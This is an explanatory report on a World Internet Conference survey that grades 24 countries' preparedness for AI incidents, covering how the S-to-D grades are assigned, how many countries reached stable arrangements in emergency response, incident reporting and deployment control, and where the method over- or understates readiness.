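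Researchers searched public documents to answer 130 detailed yes-or-no questions, grouped under 22 topics. For each topic, they graded a country S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. A country received the highest grade for which it met every condition, rather than a grade based on total points. The conference treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and doesn't publish overall scores or a ranking.

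Emergency plans, coordination and exercises all fall under one topic, so there is no separate count for each. To earn an A, a country needs a plan or procedure that covers AI; either coordination between agencies, a review after an incident or a record of restoring a system; and either an exercise or a real incident that officials have handled since the start of 2024. The World Internet Conference reports that around 40% of countries earned an S or A, and its other published figures imply that this means ten of the 24. Some of the other 14 may have a plan but lack the rest of the evidence.

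A country can therefore get the top grade for emergency response without ever holding an exercise. An A in the separate topic of cross-border cooperation does require a country to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and seven countries reached that level. Much of the evidence comes from regional networks of computer emergency teams, so the participants were probably technicians more often than ministers.

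Only six countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, and only five for controlling how companies deploy AI. A "relatively stable" grade for deployment control requires an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so all five have used their controls.

The survey probably understates how prepared some governments are. A "no" means that the researchers found no public evidence, so secret plans aren't counted. General cybersecurity rules aren't counted either unless they mention AI, so PPD-41, the directive that would probably guide the American response to a blackout caused by an AI agent, would not count by itself. The evidence also stops at 31 August 2026, before the Super Intelligence Force existed.

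In another respect, the survey is generous, because it covers whether agencies have agreed to coordinate in an emergency but not whether anyone has the authority to settle a disagreement between them. A government could earn an S even if no one had the power to resolve a dispute between its health and energy ministers over the same model.
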